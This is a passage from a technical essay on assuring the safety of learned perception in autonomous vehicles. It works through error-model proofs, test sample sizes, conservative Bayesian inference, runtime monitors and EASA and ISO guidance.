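A more pessimistic error model can also make the car safer, or at least give better grounds for thinking it safe, even though it weakens the proved bound. Suppose wider error intervals raise the proved risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 but lower the chance that the model is wrong from 1% to 0.1%. If the accident rate under a wrong model is 10%, the overall risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000.

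### Using the proof to choose the tests

The most useful reply to the total-probability argument is that a conditional proof lists the assumptions that could be wrong, so testers can check them instead of waiting for crashes. For the braking car, the earlier calculations give the risk under several wrong models. The probabilities in the second column are invented.

| What is true | Probability | Risk per 100,000 approaches | Contribution to overall risk |
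|---|---|---|---|
| The model holds | 88.9% | 1 | 0.9 |
| The miss rate is 20% instead of 10% | 10% | 32 | 3.2 |
| A miss repeats with probability 0.8 | 1% | 4,096 | 41 |
| A miss always lasts for all five frames | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

The overall risk is about 55 in 100,000. Persistent misses contribute 13 times as much to it as a doubled miss rate does, even though they are a tenth as likely. Persistent misses would almost certainly show up within 100 independent approaches. If the network detects the obstacle in at least one of the last five frames in all 100, updating the probabilities by Bayes' rule lowers the overall risk to about 4.7 in 100,000. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a doubled miss rate, and a few hundred labelled frames would be enough to tell whether the miss rate has doubled.

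On their own, 100 approaches without a failure show only that the risk is below 3% per approach, with 95% confidence. They support a much stronger conclusion here because the team had already narrowed the possibilities to four. If the team overlooked a fifth, with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per approach, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 100 approaches.

### Testing without a model

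A team could instead skip the error model and count accidents. By the same calculation as for a perception contract without violations, supporting a failure rate $p$ at 95% confidence takes

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

independent runs without a failure, or about 3 million for a rate of 1 in a million. At the earlier figure of 80 encounters an hour, 3 million approaches would take one car more than four years of continuous driving, and 100 cars about 16 days. Serious accidents are much rarer per mile, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that demonstrating very low accident rates by road testing alone takes an infeasible number of miles.

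The cars must also run the same software throughout, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes. Strictly, a team that retrains its network after 2 million runs has to start again, unless it can argue that the earlier runs still count. With a conditional guarantee, the team would have to measure the new network's errors, but it could keep the model of the controller and the dynamics.

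Direct testing needs no table of error rates, and it automatically includes persistent errors and the controller's effect on what the camera sees. But it still assumes that deployment resembles the test. Three million runs in summer don't show how the car behaves in snow. If there is a 1% chance that deployment differs in some important way, and a 10% accident rate in that case, the overall risk is again about 1 in 1,000. The total-probability argument applies to any claim of a very small risk, however the team arrived at it, so it gives no general reason to prefer testing to proof.

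### Combining a proof with road tests

Conservative Bayesian inference gives a team credit for evidence it had before testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to autonomous vehicles. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and an assessor can easily choose a prior that is too favourable without realising it. The conservative version needs only limited prior knowledge and makes the least favourable assumption about the rest.

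In a simple case, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ and wants to show that it is at most $p$. The worst prior puts all the good cases exactly at $\varepsilon$ and all the others just above $p$, where they are hardest to tell apart. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

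A conditional guarantee can supply $\theta$. Suppose a team has proved a risk of 1 in 10 million and wants 95% confidence in 1 in a million:

| Confidence in the proof before testing | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

If the assessor gives the proof only a 50% chance of being right, it does not reduce the usual 3 million runs. At 90%, it cuts them by nearly three quarters. The last row shows a weakness in the 95% confidence target, which does not limit how dangerous the car is in the other 5% of cases.

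The overall risk $R$ does take that danger into account, and testing limits it quickly. If a wrong model would cause frequent accidents, a short test will probably reveal them. If it would cause only rare ones, it adds little to the overall risk. The worst case lies in between, at an accident rate of about 1 in $n$. Whatever the accident rate under a wrong model, its contribution after $n$ runs without a failure is therefore at most about

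$$\frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{1}{e\,n}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. With a 1% chance of a wrong model, about 3,700 runs bring this contribution down to 1 in a million. On their own, 3,700 runs would support a failure rate of only 1 in 1,200 at 95% confidence. If the chance of a wrong model is really 10%, the team needs about 41,000 runs, so a rough estimate of $u$ is good enough to plan a test.

These savings depend on independent runs that represent deployment. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) drop the independence assumption. They find that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a certain level, a long series of successes eventually reduces confidence that the system is reliable enough. In some scenarios, a test without failures even gives less confidence than a test with a few. A plausible explanation is that unbroken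 success may mean only that the runs were nearly identical, so that many runs provide little more evidence than one. A few scattered failures show that the runs varied. Salako and Zhao also find that the independence assumption is sometimes conservative, and that each additional failure greatly increases the testing required.

### Which guarantees are achievable

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods don't deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components. They consider it infeasible to prove that failures never occur, because the environment is too uncertain, and they know of no practical way to obtain tight probabilistic guarantees. Their proposal is a statistical guarantee,

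$$P(\text{err} \le \epsilon) > 1-\delta$$

where err is the network's error probability in operation, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. This has the same nested form as Peper and colleagues' guarantee in the waypoint test.

Bensalem and colleagues don't think a neural network can achieve this alone, so they pair it with a runtime monitor. The monitor groups recorded cases by their features inside the network and draws a box around each group. The system accepts a new decision if it falls in a box of good decisions and rejects it if it falls in a box of bad ones. The number of recorded cases in a box can be used to bound the error probability there, for example through Hoeffding's inequality, and a separate test estimates how often new inputs will fall inside any of the boxes. They leave deriving a single guarantee from these two parts to future work.

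Their guarantee would still be conditional, because the error probability refers to the distribution of inputs in operation, while the boxes come from past data. They also note that a monitor that rejects every input makes the network perfectly safe but useless, which is an extreme form of the problem seen in the robots that got stuck behind their shields. The experiments on perception nonetheless support their position well. Methods with a guaranteed bound for a measured risk of 10% or 15% often met it, but nobody has shown that a perception system meets a proved bound near 1 in 100,000.

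Some researchers have proposed much broader guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in an AI system's safety. The approaches it describes would prove that a system meets a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world. Such a guarantee depends on the world model being right, just as a closed-loop guarantee depends on its perception error model.

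The paper maintains that such guarantees could be feasible and that the resulting systems could remain competitive. Bensalem and colleagues had given reasons for doubt a year earlier. Learned systems often lack a precise specification, and methods that compute approximate bounds handle networks of up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks have millions. The total-probability argument adds another difficulty, because a model of everything a powerful AI system might affect would be far harder to check than an error model for a braking car, which a team can at least compare with recorded drives. Developers could also meet the burden of proof with tests and monitoring, so the case for placing it on them doesn't depend on solving this problem.

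### What aviation and road-vehicle guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published some of the most detailed guidance on learned components. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says applicants should show that the system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, and that they have controlled how they collect, select and label their data and how representative the data are. Its suggested questions for regulators include how an operator will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. The amount of evidence should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

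These expectations closely match the premise that deployment resembles the data. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the operational design domain also serves as a framework for selecting and preparing data under EASA's guidance. Applicants must show that they have covered the whole domain without critical gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026).

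Bounding the error rate in every combination of conditions takes a lot of data, even for a small domain. If five conditions, such as light and rain, each have four levels, there are 1,024 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate in one combination is below 1% takes about 300 independent images without an error, so covering all 1,024 takes roughly 307,000. An error rate of 1% per image would still be far too high for many controllers, and the calculation ignores any condition the team forgot to include.

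Most of this is not yet binding. EASA's second concept paper on AI, from March 2024, offers guidance. The agency proposed its first detailed rules in November 2025, which would cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to the public comments. EASA's third concept paper, released for consultation in June 2026, addresses advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

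For road vehicles, Bensalem and colleagues distinguish two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a component's performance is limited or its specification is incomplete. If a network misses a pedestrian in fog while every camera and processor works as designed, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. Bensalem and colleagues complain that current standards and guidelines give only high-level principles and leave engineers to work out the concrete methods. A team that follows these standards and guidelines must still decide how likely its error model is to be wrong.
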